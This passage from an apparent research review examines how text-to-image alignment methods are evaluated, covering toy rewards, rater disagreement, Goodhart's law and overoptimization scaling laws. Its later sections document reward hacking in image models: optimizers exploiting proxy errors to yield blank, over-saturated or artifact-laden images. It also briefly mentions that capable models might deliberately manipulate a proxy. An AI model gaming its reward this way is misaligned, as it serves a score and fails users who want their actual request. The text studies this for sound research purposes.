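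Unequal sampling budgets can make two rewards appear to agree when they do not. Drawing more images raises the expected score of the best one on any reward that varies between images. A table comparing best-of-1, best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 would therefore show a rank correlation of 1.00 between any two rewards, even opposites such as brightness and darkness, given enough images to average out chance. The correlation would come entirely from the budgets, since all four rows use the same algorithm. Two of Ramesh and Mardani's six methods, naive sampling and best-of-4, also differ only in budget.

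Three methods also account for most of the agreement between rewards. On every reward and both models, ε-greedy search ranks first, tree search second and naive sampling last. With those places fixed, the rank correlation between two rewards cannot fall below 0.77, whatever the order of the other three methods. On EDM, beam search, zero-order search and best-of-4 rank in a different order under each of the three rewards, and across these methods alone, compressibility and the classifier correlate at −0.5. Zero-order search does worse than best-of-4 on compressibility despite making 20 times as many network calls. On Stable Diffusion the order is more consistent, but the same three methods have CLIP scores between 0.267 and 0.269, so the perfect correlation between CLIP and compressibility depends on differences that could easily change in a new run.

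ε-greedy search beat zero-order search six times while making the same number of calls, so budget cannot explain its wins. These results are the best evidence in the two experiments for an advantage that carries over between rewards. But they compare only two closely related algorithms, and two methods are too few for a meaningful rank correlation.

#### Agreement that is too strong

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, ask for two kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other traits, so a high correlation can count against a test. They cite a study of schoolchildren published in 1934, in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with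 their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently depended more on the measurement method than on the children's courtesy or honesty.

Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring several traits in several ways, to separate the effect of a trait on the scores from the effect of the way it is measured. In Ramesh and Mardani's experiments, the alignment methods correspond to the people tested and the rewards correspond to the traits. But there is only one way of measuring, because each score comes from the function that the method optimized. Campbell and Fiske warn that results for several traits measured in only one way can disguise how poor the measures are.

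The meaning of the correlations depends on what one wants to measure. If the aim is to compare optimizers, then brightness, compressibility and CLIP are three tests of one ability, and their agreement is convergent evidence, though fairly weak because the tests have so much else in common. Campbell and Fiske would place it closer to reliability than to validity. If the CLIP result is meant to show that a method follows prompts well, the same agreement is a problem. On Stable Diffusion, compressibility ranks the methods in exactly the same order as CLIP, and file size has nothing to do with the prompt, so the ranking gives no specific information about following prompts.

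Measuring each property in a second way would help distinguish the two interpretations. People could rate how bright the images look and how well they match their prompts. If CLIP measures something specific about matching prompts, the methods' CLIP scores should agree better with people's ratings of the match than with the brightness or compressibility scores. Ramesh and Mardani report no human ratings, so their data cannot show whether they do.

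Without human ratings, the correlations also leave the premise about human intent untested. CLIP at least takes the prompt into account, but it is a doubtful substitute for those ratings. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with measures that haven't been properly validated can create "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend, using arrests as a proxy for crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests, and that agreement would hide the fault they share. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for construct validity in only 53.4 percent of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, so the problem extends beyond images.

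### The white image and the black lizard

Ramesh and Mardani's own results provide some evidence against the premise about human intent. Their search has a setting, λ, that controls how far each step may move from the current noise. When λ was high enough, both zero-order and ε-greedy search occasionally produced completely white images under the brightness reward and single-color images under the compressibility reward. They explain that large steps let the search reach noise far outside the range the model normally receives, where the image no longer has to match the prompt.

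They then suggest that one could see this as "extreme efficacy" of their method. That is fair as a claim about optimization, since white is the brightest possible image and a search that finds it has solved its problem. But the blank image fails anyone who asked for a picture of something. Efficacy alone therefore does not determine how well a method serves human intent.

Ramesh and Mardani have two replies. The first is that reducing λ easily avoids the problem. Their tests partly support this. The average reward was highest with λ between 0.1 and 0.2 and fell steeply when λ was much larger, so a researcher who tuned λ on the reward alone would also move away from the values that produced blank images.

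Their main results cast some doubt on how much this achieves. With λ at 0.15, ε-greedy search on EDM still reached an average brightness of 0.981. In an image with that score, a pure black subject on a pure white background would fill less than 2 percent of the picture, or about 77 of its 4,096 pixels. A pale subject could be larger, but on average these images must be close to white. The problem is less severe on Stable Diffusion, where the average of 0.711 would let a black subject fill up to 29 percent of the picture.

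The second reply is that blank images appear only with rewards that ignore the prompt. A classifier or a CLIP score would presumably give a white image a low score when the prompt asks for a toucan. This is a reasonable defense of the search, since the fault lies in the reward the researchers chose. But it does not defend toy rewards, because brightness and compressibility both ignore the prompt, which is the only information the system has about what the user wants.

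The prompt "a black lizard" shows what can happen in cases less extreme than a white image. Ramesh and Mardani take their images for such hard prompts as evidence that their method follows the prompt and avoids mode collapse, in which a model produces nearly the same output every time. They argue that methods like theirs avoid mode collapse because they only search over noise and leave the model unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the white images, which came from the same kind of search.

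Suppose a black lizard fills 30 percent of a picture and the background has a luminance of 0.6. The average brightness is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Raising the background's luminance to 0.9 increases the score to 0.63, and a user who wanted a brighter picture would probably be pleased. Shrinking the lizard to 10 percent of the picture and raising the background's luminance only to 0.7 also gives 0.63. The reward cannot distinguish between the two pictures, although the lizard in the second is a third of its former size. Hiding part of the lizard behind something pale would also raise the score.

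Ramesh and Mardani's searches used these strategies repeatedly. As they say, a faithful image and a high score can occur together, but keeping the lizard does not raise the score. Only the original model and the limit on λ help keep it in the picture. A stronger search under the same limit would have more ways to replace lizard with background.

Researchers could test whether the brighter images were also better by showing people the prompt and the unlabeled images from all six methods, then asking which image they would choose. They would first have to decide what to tell the participants, because someone who typed only "a black lizard" never asked for a bright picture and might well prefer the image from naive sampling.

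## Human intent as a contested objective

The brightness of an image x is a function b(x) of the image alone, but whether the image is what someone wanted also depends on the prompt c and the user u. Blur spoils most photographs, for example, but a user who asks for a blurred, badly lit snapshot wants exactly that. Two people who type "a black lizard" may have different pictures in mind, and each may rate the same picture differently six months later. How well an image matches intent is therefore at best a function t(x, c, u), and researchers can observe it only through people's answers, which contain errors.

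People can disagree about brightness too. Tang and colleagues define it differently from Ramesh and Mardani, but either group could adopt the other's formula without giving up anything it cares about. People who disagree about whether a picture is good don't usually settle it that way.

### Disputes that no formula settles

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compares two claims about a picture. If someone says that it "is painted in oils", a critic may reply that the paint is tempera, and both know what sort of evidence would decide the matter. If someone says that it "is a work of art", the two may disagree about how to use the words "work of art" in the first place. Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if using it properly inevitably involves endless disputes about what its proper use is. He sets five conditions:

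1. The concept credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people judge its worth as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some understanding of their criteria.

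He illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. One team relies on bowling speed, and others on direction, height, swerve or spin. There are no points or official judges. Each team's supporters call it the champions because they believe it plays the game best. At any time, one team has the largest and loudest following, which makes it the "effective champions", but the other supporters do not accept that it therefore plays best. Similarly, a majority vote among raters shows which picture is more popular, but does not give the raters who disagreed a reason to change their minds.

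Gallie considers the objection that the teams have different aims, and that the word "champions" hides this. He replies that they are competing for the same title if they all developed their styles by imitating the same exemplar, an earlier team or tradition that they all recognize as showing how to play. Painters and critics who argue about art may well meet this test. Paid raters who click on one of two pictures usually don't meet the fifth condition, because they never learn the other raters' criteria. So the concept of a good picture may be contested in Gallie's sense, but a spread of ratings is not enough to show it, because some raters may have made mistakes, used the scale differently or had no opinion.

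### How often raters disagree

Researchers often report agreement between raters as kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Two people choosing between two images at random would agree half the time, so if two raters agree on 75 percent of pairs, κ is 0.5.

How much people agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. *NegT2IBench* (2026) had three people check each of 600 images against factual statements about its content. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) asked people which of two images fitted a prompt, and told them not to favor the more attractive or realistic one. *CulturalFrames* (2025) collected ratings of culturally specific images from several people in each country. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024)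 examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two collections of human judgements on pairs of language-model responses.

| What the raters judged | Source | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether statements about an image are true | *NegT2IBench* | 0.72 |
| Which image fits the prompt, leaving beauty aside | *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* | 0.68 |
| How well an image fits its prompt | *CulturalFrames* | 0.18 to 0.41 |
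| Image quality | *CulturalFrames* | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Overall score for an image | *CulturalFrames* | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Helpfulness of a response (HelpSteer2) | Zhang and colleagues | 0.39 |
| Which response is better (MultiPref) | Zhang and colleagues | 0.27 |

These studies use different versions of kappa, so small differences between rows mean little. The version that produced the very low overall scores treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, which understates agreement on five-point scales. Even so, people agree far more about what an image contains than about how good it is.

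Zhang and colleagues count a pair of responses as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverge. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters gave the same answer for only about a quarter of the items.

The largest collection of image preferences reports better agreement. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, gathered 1.17 million comparisons to train the preference model of that name, mostly with 9 to 19 raters per pair. Average agreement was 76.5 percent, up from 59.9 percent in an earlier collection. But raters could take part only if they agreed with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. This probably excluded careless raters, but it also excluded attentive ones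 whose taste differed from the panel's. Of the pairs these raters judged, Ma and colleagues trained only on those with more than 95 percent confidence, so the training data included few of the cases that divide people.

Disagreement among people also limits how well any reward model can match human choices. When reward models fall short, as in the survey by Liu and colleagues, some of the gap must come from that disagreement.

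### Disagreement and measurement error

People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored a set of images again after six months, and the two rounds agreed with a κ of 0.54. The scores seemed to change because the rater had become more sensitive to errors in the images. This is only one person, but if the result is typical, much of the disagreement between people would remain even if they all had the same taste.

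The form of the question also contributes to disagreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the beauty of images. When they scored images one at a time from 1 to 5, each expert's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and their share of extreme scores ranged from 10 to 81 percent. When they chose between two images, their rankings agreed more closely. Some experts who seemed to disagree about the images had only used the scale differently.

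Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort the answers that people give when rating language models into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A constructed preference is one that people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artifact results from a fault in the procedure, such as a rater misreading the task. Only the fourth type, a genuine preference, reflects a real attitude, though that attitude may be partly formed.

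Researchers looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once, and counted a difference of 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, 20 percent of these pairs were inconsistent. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Of the 44 inconsistent cases in which the material was identical, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only inconsistent cases, so they do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes.

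In a second collection of ratings, on how harmful prompts are, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the results more lenient. However, a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limits of the scale may explain part of the effect.

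Repeating a question, rewording it or changing the order of the options can expose these errors. If two people keep giving opposite answers under all these changes, random error no longer explains the difference, but they may still be interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. A clearer question would resolve that disagreement, but not one between people who understand the question the same way and want different things.

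Much of the disagreement seems to have reasons behind it. Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and noted why raters might have differed, allowing several causes per pair. Length was a cause in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Unclear prompts were a cause in about a fifth of cases, and errors in the responses were a cause in 14 and 24 percent, respectively. This shows that the disagreements have sensible explanations, but not that each rater would give the same answer again. In *CulturalFrames*, average scores also differed between men and women and between age groups, which random error would be unlikely to produce.

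### Averaging opposite tastes

Suppose that half of all users want dark, moody portraits and the other half want bright, airy ones. Both groups rate three versions of a portrait from 1 to 10, and users keep a picture only if they rate it 8 or higher:

| Portrait | Group A | Group B | Average | Users who keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 50% |
| Gray | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0% |
| Bright | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 50% |

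A method that maximizes the average rating returns the gray portrait, which nobody keeps. *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar complaint from the developers of the image model Flux Krea, who argued that averaging tastes leaves nobody happy. The result depends on how people rate the compromise. If both groups rated the gray portrait at 5, the dark and bright ones would tie for the best average, and either choice would leave half the users with a picture they rate 1.

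Preference models, however, usually learn from comparisons. With equal groups, every comparison between two of these portraits splits evenly, so the portrait that everyone finds mediocre wins as often as one that half the users love. If Group A grows to 60 percent, the dark portrait wins both its comparisons by 60 to 40. A model trained on the majority's choices then learns Group A's taste and nothing about Group B's.

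Reward models trained in the usual way also tend to hide disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores. Its rewards for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when raters agreed, and still by 1.22 points when they diverged.

Choosing between the average and the majority is partly a moral decision, since it determines who gets what they want. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, that treats the choice as a moral one. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that training on average preferences is often called democratic even though it smooths over legitimate differences.

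In the example, the best solution is to give each group its own portrait, which earns a 10 from everyone. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "personalization" for fitting a response to the individual, and distinguishes it from the question of how a model's behavior should reflect many people's preferences at once. Personalization works only if the system can find out which group a user belongs to.

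Real raters sometimes disagree without splitting into opposing camps. In *TASTE* (2026), two groups of five designers judged AI-generated graphics. In each group, one designer disagreed with the others on most criteria, and there was no sign of opposing camps. Averaging ratings does less harm in this case than when raters are split, but groups of five are too small to rule out a split among users in general.

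### Requests for unattractive images

Artists use blur, noise and clashing colors on purpose, for example in satire. Guo and colleagues tested what happens when a user explicitly asks for something that most people find ugly. They had a vision-language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that each asked for several faults, such as in lighting, color or detail. Ten image models then made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten one.

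They showed both images to several reward models along with the rewritten prompt, and checked which image got the higher score. The correct answer was the image that fitted the rewritten prompt better, according to a large vision-language model. Leaving out ties, the reward models and two general image-text matching models chose correctly at these rates:

| Model | Trained on preferences | Correct choices |
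|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

Several of these reward models started as CLIP or BLIP, so they probably lost some of this ability when they were trained on human preferences. HPSv3 scored worse than chance, but it uses a different network, so its score can't be read as a drop from an earlier CLIP or BLIP score. Its training data might explain the result, since the pairs on which nearly everyone agrees may often be those in which one picture is prettier, but neither study tested this.

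A model supplied the correct answers, which is a weakness in a study of how models misjudge images. Guo and colleagues compared the model's choices with those of 18 people on 40 images and found that, excluding ties, they agreed 92.3 percent of the time. The scores in their paper also imply that the deliberately flawed image was the correct answer in nearly every pair, so a program that always chose the uglier picture would have scored close to 100 percent. This makes the experiment a good test for a bias toward conventional beauty, but it is a poor measure of how well a model understands prompts in general.

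Training an image model on such rewards sometimes made it worse at these requests. The image from the rewritten prompt was the better fit in 56.0 percent of cases for Flux Dev, but in 36.3 percent for a version trained further on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore changed the rate only from 70.7 to 68.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Google's Nano Banana reached 99 percent, so the requests were not too hard to follow. A method that is better at raising HPSv3 may well be worse for users who make such requests.

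### Seven ratings of the same images

A single overall preference can also hide what people are responding to. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images overall and on six attributes: beauty, visual artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and whether the requested objects were present. Several models then compared the same pairs.

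On the overall rating, the language model GPT-4o agreed with people at a κ of 0.176, and PickScore at 0.164. Their correlations with the human ratings were higher, at 0.46 and 0.50. Parthasarathy and colleagues say the models align well with people overall, which seems generous for kappas this low. But only one person rated each pair, so how well two people would have agreed is unknown.

People's overall ratings were strongly correlated with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, which was closely related to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rating. People who saw problems with anatomy, for example, also tended to report artifacts, while GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes were barely related to each other. This resembles Gallie's third condition, in which judges weigh the same parts of an achievement differently. Two such judges can agree about most images and still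 disagree whenever a beautiful picture leaves out something the user asked for.

The people in this study had not written the prompts, which came from a standard collection, and that may be one reason the requested objects seemed to matter so little to them. Someone who needs a picture of three red cups for a recipe will care about the number of cups, but a stranger comparing two pictures may just choose the nicer one. Ratings by strangers therefore measure t(x, c, u) with u as the rater instead of the person who wants the picture.

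### The circularity objection

LaCroix argues that better measurement cannot solve the problem. A benchmark that measures how well a reward represents the true objective has to compare the two, so it needs a formal version of the true objective. But people use proxies because they cannot write that version down. If they could reliably measure the gap between the proxy and the objective, they could use that measure to design a better proxy. He grants that measurement may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks, but concludes that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring degrees of misalignment is "impossible in principle".

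In the notation above, calculating the gap between a reward r(x, c) and the target t(x, c, u) for every image and user requires a formula for t. Anyone who had that formula would use it as the reward, leaving no gap to measure.

This is convincing as an argument against an exact formula for the gap. The gap can still be estimated, because people can recognize what they want without being able to define it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks without clear criteria fuzzy and notes that some of them are easy to judge. Almost anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus, though it is hard to specify what makes the answer correct. Suppose that 200 users each write a prompt and choose between two of the resulting images, and the reward scores the chosen image higher in 140 cases. Without anyone defining a good picture, we can then estimate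 that the reward agrees with such users about 70 percent of the time, give or take 6 points.

Researchers can know that a proxy reward fails in 30 percent of cases without knowing how to repair it. They can train a new reward model on users' judgements, but they will then need new judgements to test it. Though this process never produces a perfect reward, researchers can use the judgements to estimate the error at every stage.

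LaCroix recommends asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Asking "for whom" matters even for a simple estimate. In the earlier example, a reward that always favors dark portraits over bright ones agrees with half the users. It scores 50 percent, the same as a reward that chooses at random, even though it suits Group A perfectly.

### When people judge badly

The reply to LaCroix depends on people being able to tell whether an output is what they wanted. Bowkis and colleagues consider AI systems that carry out safety research, which involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A reviewer may approve a convincing but mistaken argument. They compare this to how 19th-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible ether.

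Adding raters helps only if their mistakes are independent. If each of nine people has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority is right about 27 percent of the time, and adding more people lowers that chance further. High agreement doesn't rule out this problem, because people who share a misconception also agree with each other. Training a system on their approval makes the problem worse, since the remaining mistakes tend to be ones people overlook.

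Judging images is usually much easier than judging research, but people still make mistakes. Parthasarathy and colleagues generated human figures with normal or impossible joint positions, so they knew the right answer. A human evaluator was correct 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent on a task about where objects were in a picture. The general-purpose models, from 2024, scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In *NegT2IBench*, raters were unanimous on 88.3 percent of positive statements about an image but on only 70.2 percent of negated ones, such as a claim that something is absent.

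Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can judge reliably but other people cannot, and treating the experts' verdicts as the correct answers. For example, a botanist could check how often ordinary users accept a drawing of a flower with the wrong number of petals. This would reveal factual errors that users would want corrected. It would not help with the portraits, because no expert can say that a user who wants a bright portrait is mistaken.

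## Overoptimization when the reward is only a proxy

People's judgements of images contain errors and disagreements, so a reward model that learns from them will sometimes give a high score to an image that few users would choose. For a given prompt and user, the reward r(x) is the target t(x) plus an error e(x):

r(x) = t(x) + e(x)

A method can raise r by making better pictures, by finding pictures on which the error e is large, or both. But when researchers define the goal as brightness, r and t are the same function and e is zero for every image, so the experiment can't show how a method behaves when the reward is wrong.

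A test with a toy reward can show damage to things that the reward leaves out. *MIRA* (2025) pairs a brightness reward with prompts for black animals, as Tang and colleagues had done, and compares its own method with theirs. After 50 optimization steps, Tang and colleagues' method had produced an unrealistic, overly white image, while *MIRA*'s method still followed the prompt. The damage is visible only in the images, because the white image scores well on brightness.

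Ignoring the prompt, as a brightness reward does, is also a crude fault. A preference model's score depends on the prompt, but its errors are subtler, such as scoring a color photograph above the black-and-white one the user asked for. A method that keeps a lizard black under a brightness reward may still exploit such errors.

### Goodhart's law and the best-of-N curve

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized responses against a small model, the proxy, and used the large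 one to measure the true reward.

For best-of-N sampling, the gain in true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The number a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it still fitted. Larger proxies had a smaller b.

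Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every gain in the proxy is real:

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

When the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of the gain in the proxy is real. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy suggests, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed mainly to outputs unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They also warn that their curve could stop holding once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

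### When the stronger method does worse

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.1. Method A stops at d = 4, and method B, the stronger optimizer, stops at d = 8. A toy reward has no errors to exploit, so b = 0 in that case.

| Reward | Method A (d = 4) | Method B (d = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Toy reward, b = 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Flawed proxy, b = 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

B ranks first on the toy reward, and a researcher who looked only at scores from the flawed proxy would also rank it first, but A has the higher true reward. The true-reward curve peaks at d = a/2b = 5, with a gain of 2.5, and falls back to zero at d = 10.

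A little algebra shows when this happens. If the methods stop at d₁ and d₂, with d₂ the larger, the difference between them is

R(d₂) − R(d₁) = (d₂ − d₁)(a − b(d₁ + d₂))

The stronger method does worse only if d₁ + d₂ is greater than a/b. In the example, the sum is 12 and a/b is 10. If B had stopped at 5.5, it would have won with a gain of about 2.48. The ranking does not reverse if both methods stop before the peak, or if b is zero.

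The example assumes that both methods follow the same curve and that d measures the same thing for each. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-N for the same improvement. Reinforcement learning also followed a different curve, d(a − b log d). When they plotted true reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The straight line for the toy reward is also a simplification, since brightness cannot rise above 1.

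The distances in the example are also far beyond what best-of-N can reach. By the usual formula, d = 4 would take about 24 million samples per prompt, while the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues used give a d of about 3.2. With a worse proxy, though, a reversal could occur within that range. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, choosing the best of 150 samples gains about 1.0, but the best of 60,000 gains about 0.66.

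Defenders of toy benchmarks can reasonably reply that researchers can always stop a stronger optimizer early. If they stop B at d = 5, it beats A and probably gets there with less computation. But to know where to stop, they need a measure of the target, and a toy reward doesn't provide one.

### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best stopping point depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. They assume that the true rewards of possible outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They then prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

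σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence, so K = d², and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, K, applies because a method that stays close to the original model can be only so selective. The second applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons contain no information about other outputs. Once K reaches roughly log(pM), the data can't guide further optimization, which may start to exploit errors.

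A toy reward needs no comparisons, so only the first limit remains. Optimizing harder can therefore always help, and the strongest optimizer looks best.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people and with the number of comparisons, M, ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best true reward that best-of-N reached grew in line with √(log M), which explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation across their settings. Plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth is slow either way. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent.

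In both these studies, a model supplied the "true" reward, so the measured errors don't include any difference between that model's outputs and what people want.

### Reward hacking in image models

Reward hacking occurs when a method raises a reward by exploiting its flaws. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, checked for it by having three people judge whether each of 27,500 images matched its prompt. For prompts that asked for a certain number of objects, CLIP scored a matching image above a non-matching one only about 60 percent of the time, and PickScore did so 73 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on poorly matched rewards like these damaged the images most. Their remedy compares an image's score for a prompt such as "two dogs" with its scores for similar prompts such as "three dogs", and gives full credit only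 if the right prompt scores clearly higher. Combined with averaging two reward models, this raised that rate to 81 percent, and the fine-tuned models won twice as many human comparisons on how well images matched their prompts.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared how several rewards affected one image generator, Janus-Pro. They trained it separately with the preference model HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, and ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether an image fits its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with the detector. They tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps.

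Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for composition and for matching the prompt. Training on the detector or ORM had roughly the opposite effect. HPS also led to over-saturated colors, while the detector and ORM led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Under all four rewards, the images contained duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and objects that merged into each other.

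To find out why the rewards did not prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53 percent of pairs and the aesthetic predictor did so in 42 percent, so neither did much better than chance. They then used about 200 labelled images to refine a question asking a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The resulting artifact reward was right about 80 percent of the time.

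They added it to each of the other rewards and tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores images for consistency with the prompt (70 percent of the total), realism and beauty.

| Reward used in training | Small model | Small model, with artifact reward | Large model | Large model, with artifact reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | – | 0.469 | – |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
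| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

The artifact reward helped in all eight comparisons. Combining HPS with the detector also helped, though the combined run still produced artifacts. HPS alone made the small model much better than no training did. On the large model, HPS alone left the total score below the untrained model's, because realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475, although beauty rose from 0.553 to 0.653. The same reward can therefore improve a weak model and harm a better one. These results still need checking with people because the judge was another AI model.

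Some of the damage appears only late in training. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on CLIP alone and tracked its scores on three other reward models. ICT, like CLIP, measures how well image and text match, while HPS and HP measure human preference.

| Score | Change after 200 steps | Change after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
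| CLIP | +3.40% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −4.38% |

Someone who stopped after 200 steps would have seen almost no harm. But the preference scores never rose, so this differs from the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. CLIP and the preference models partly measure different things.

Ba and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on methods that aim for the same maximum reward on every prompt, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Their method sets a separate goal for each prompt, based on the best combinations of scores among sampled images. It also drops a weak reward model at the first signs of damage. The method won nearly 80 percent of comparisons in human evaluations, but only 17 percent of its images improved on all four rewards at once, which a table of averages would not show.

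### Reversals between real methods

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) contains a reversal much like the one in the worked example. It compares two methods, FlowDPO and ThermoDPO, for training a version of the image model FLUX.2 on pairs of images that differed in how well they rendered text. The text rendering score rose from 0.548 before training to 0.835 with FlowDPO and 0.724 with ThermoDPO. ThermoDPO scored higher on the other three measures, which were two reward models and GenEval, a test of whether the requested objects are present. A researcher who ranked the methods by the reward they had trained on would choose FlowDPO, even though it did worse on the others.

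*GARDO* (2025) describes how a text-rendering score can rise while pictures get worse. The trained model produced noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) mentions gigantic text pasted across the image. Text rendering is useful to many people, unlike brightness, but neither reward measures the rest of the picture.

A stronger optimizer does not always do more harm. In *Reward Score Matching* (2026), improved training methods achieved higher GenEval rewards without clear signs of additional reward hacking. The CLIP score also rose, and PickScore fell only slightly, late in training. One would expect these results if training had stopped near or before the peak in true quality.

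Researchers can compare methods at the same reward to separate how well each method raises the reward from the damage it does. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained every method until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then compared them on other measures. The paper's new method ranked first or second on each. When training continued, its images remained good until the aesthetic score reached about 7, then deteriorated slightly. A comparison at one fixed score would not have shown this decline, so it helps to compare methods at several scores.

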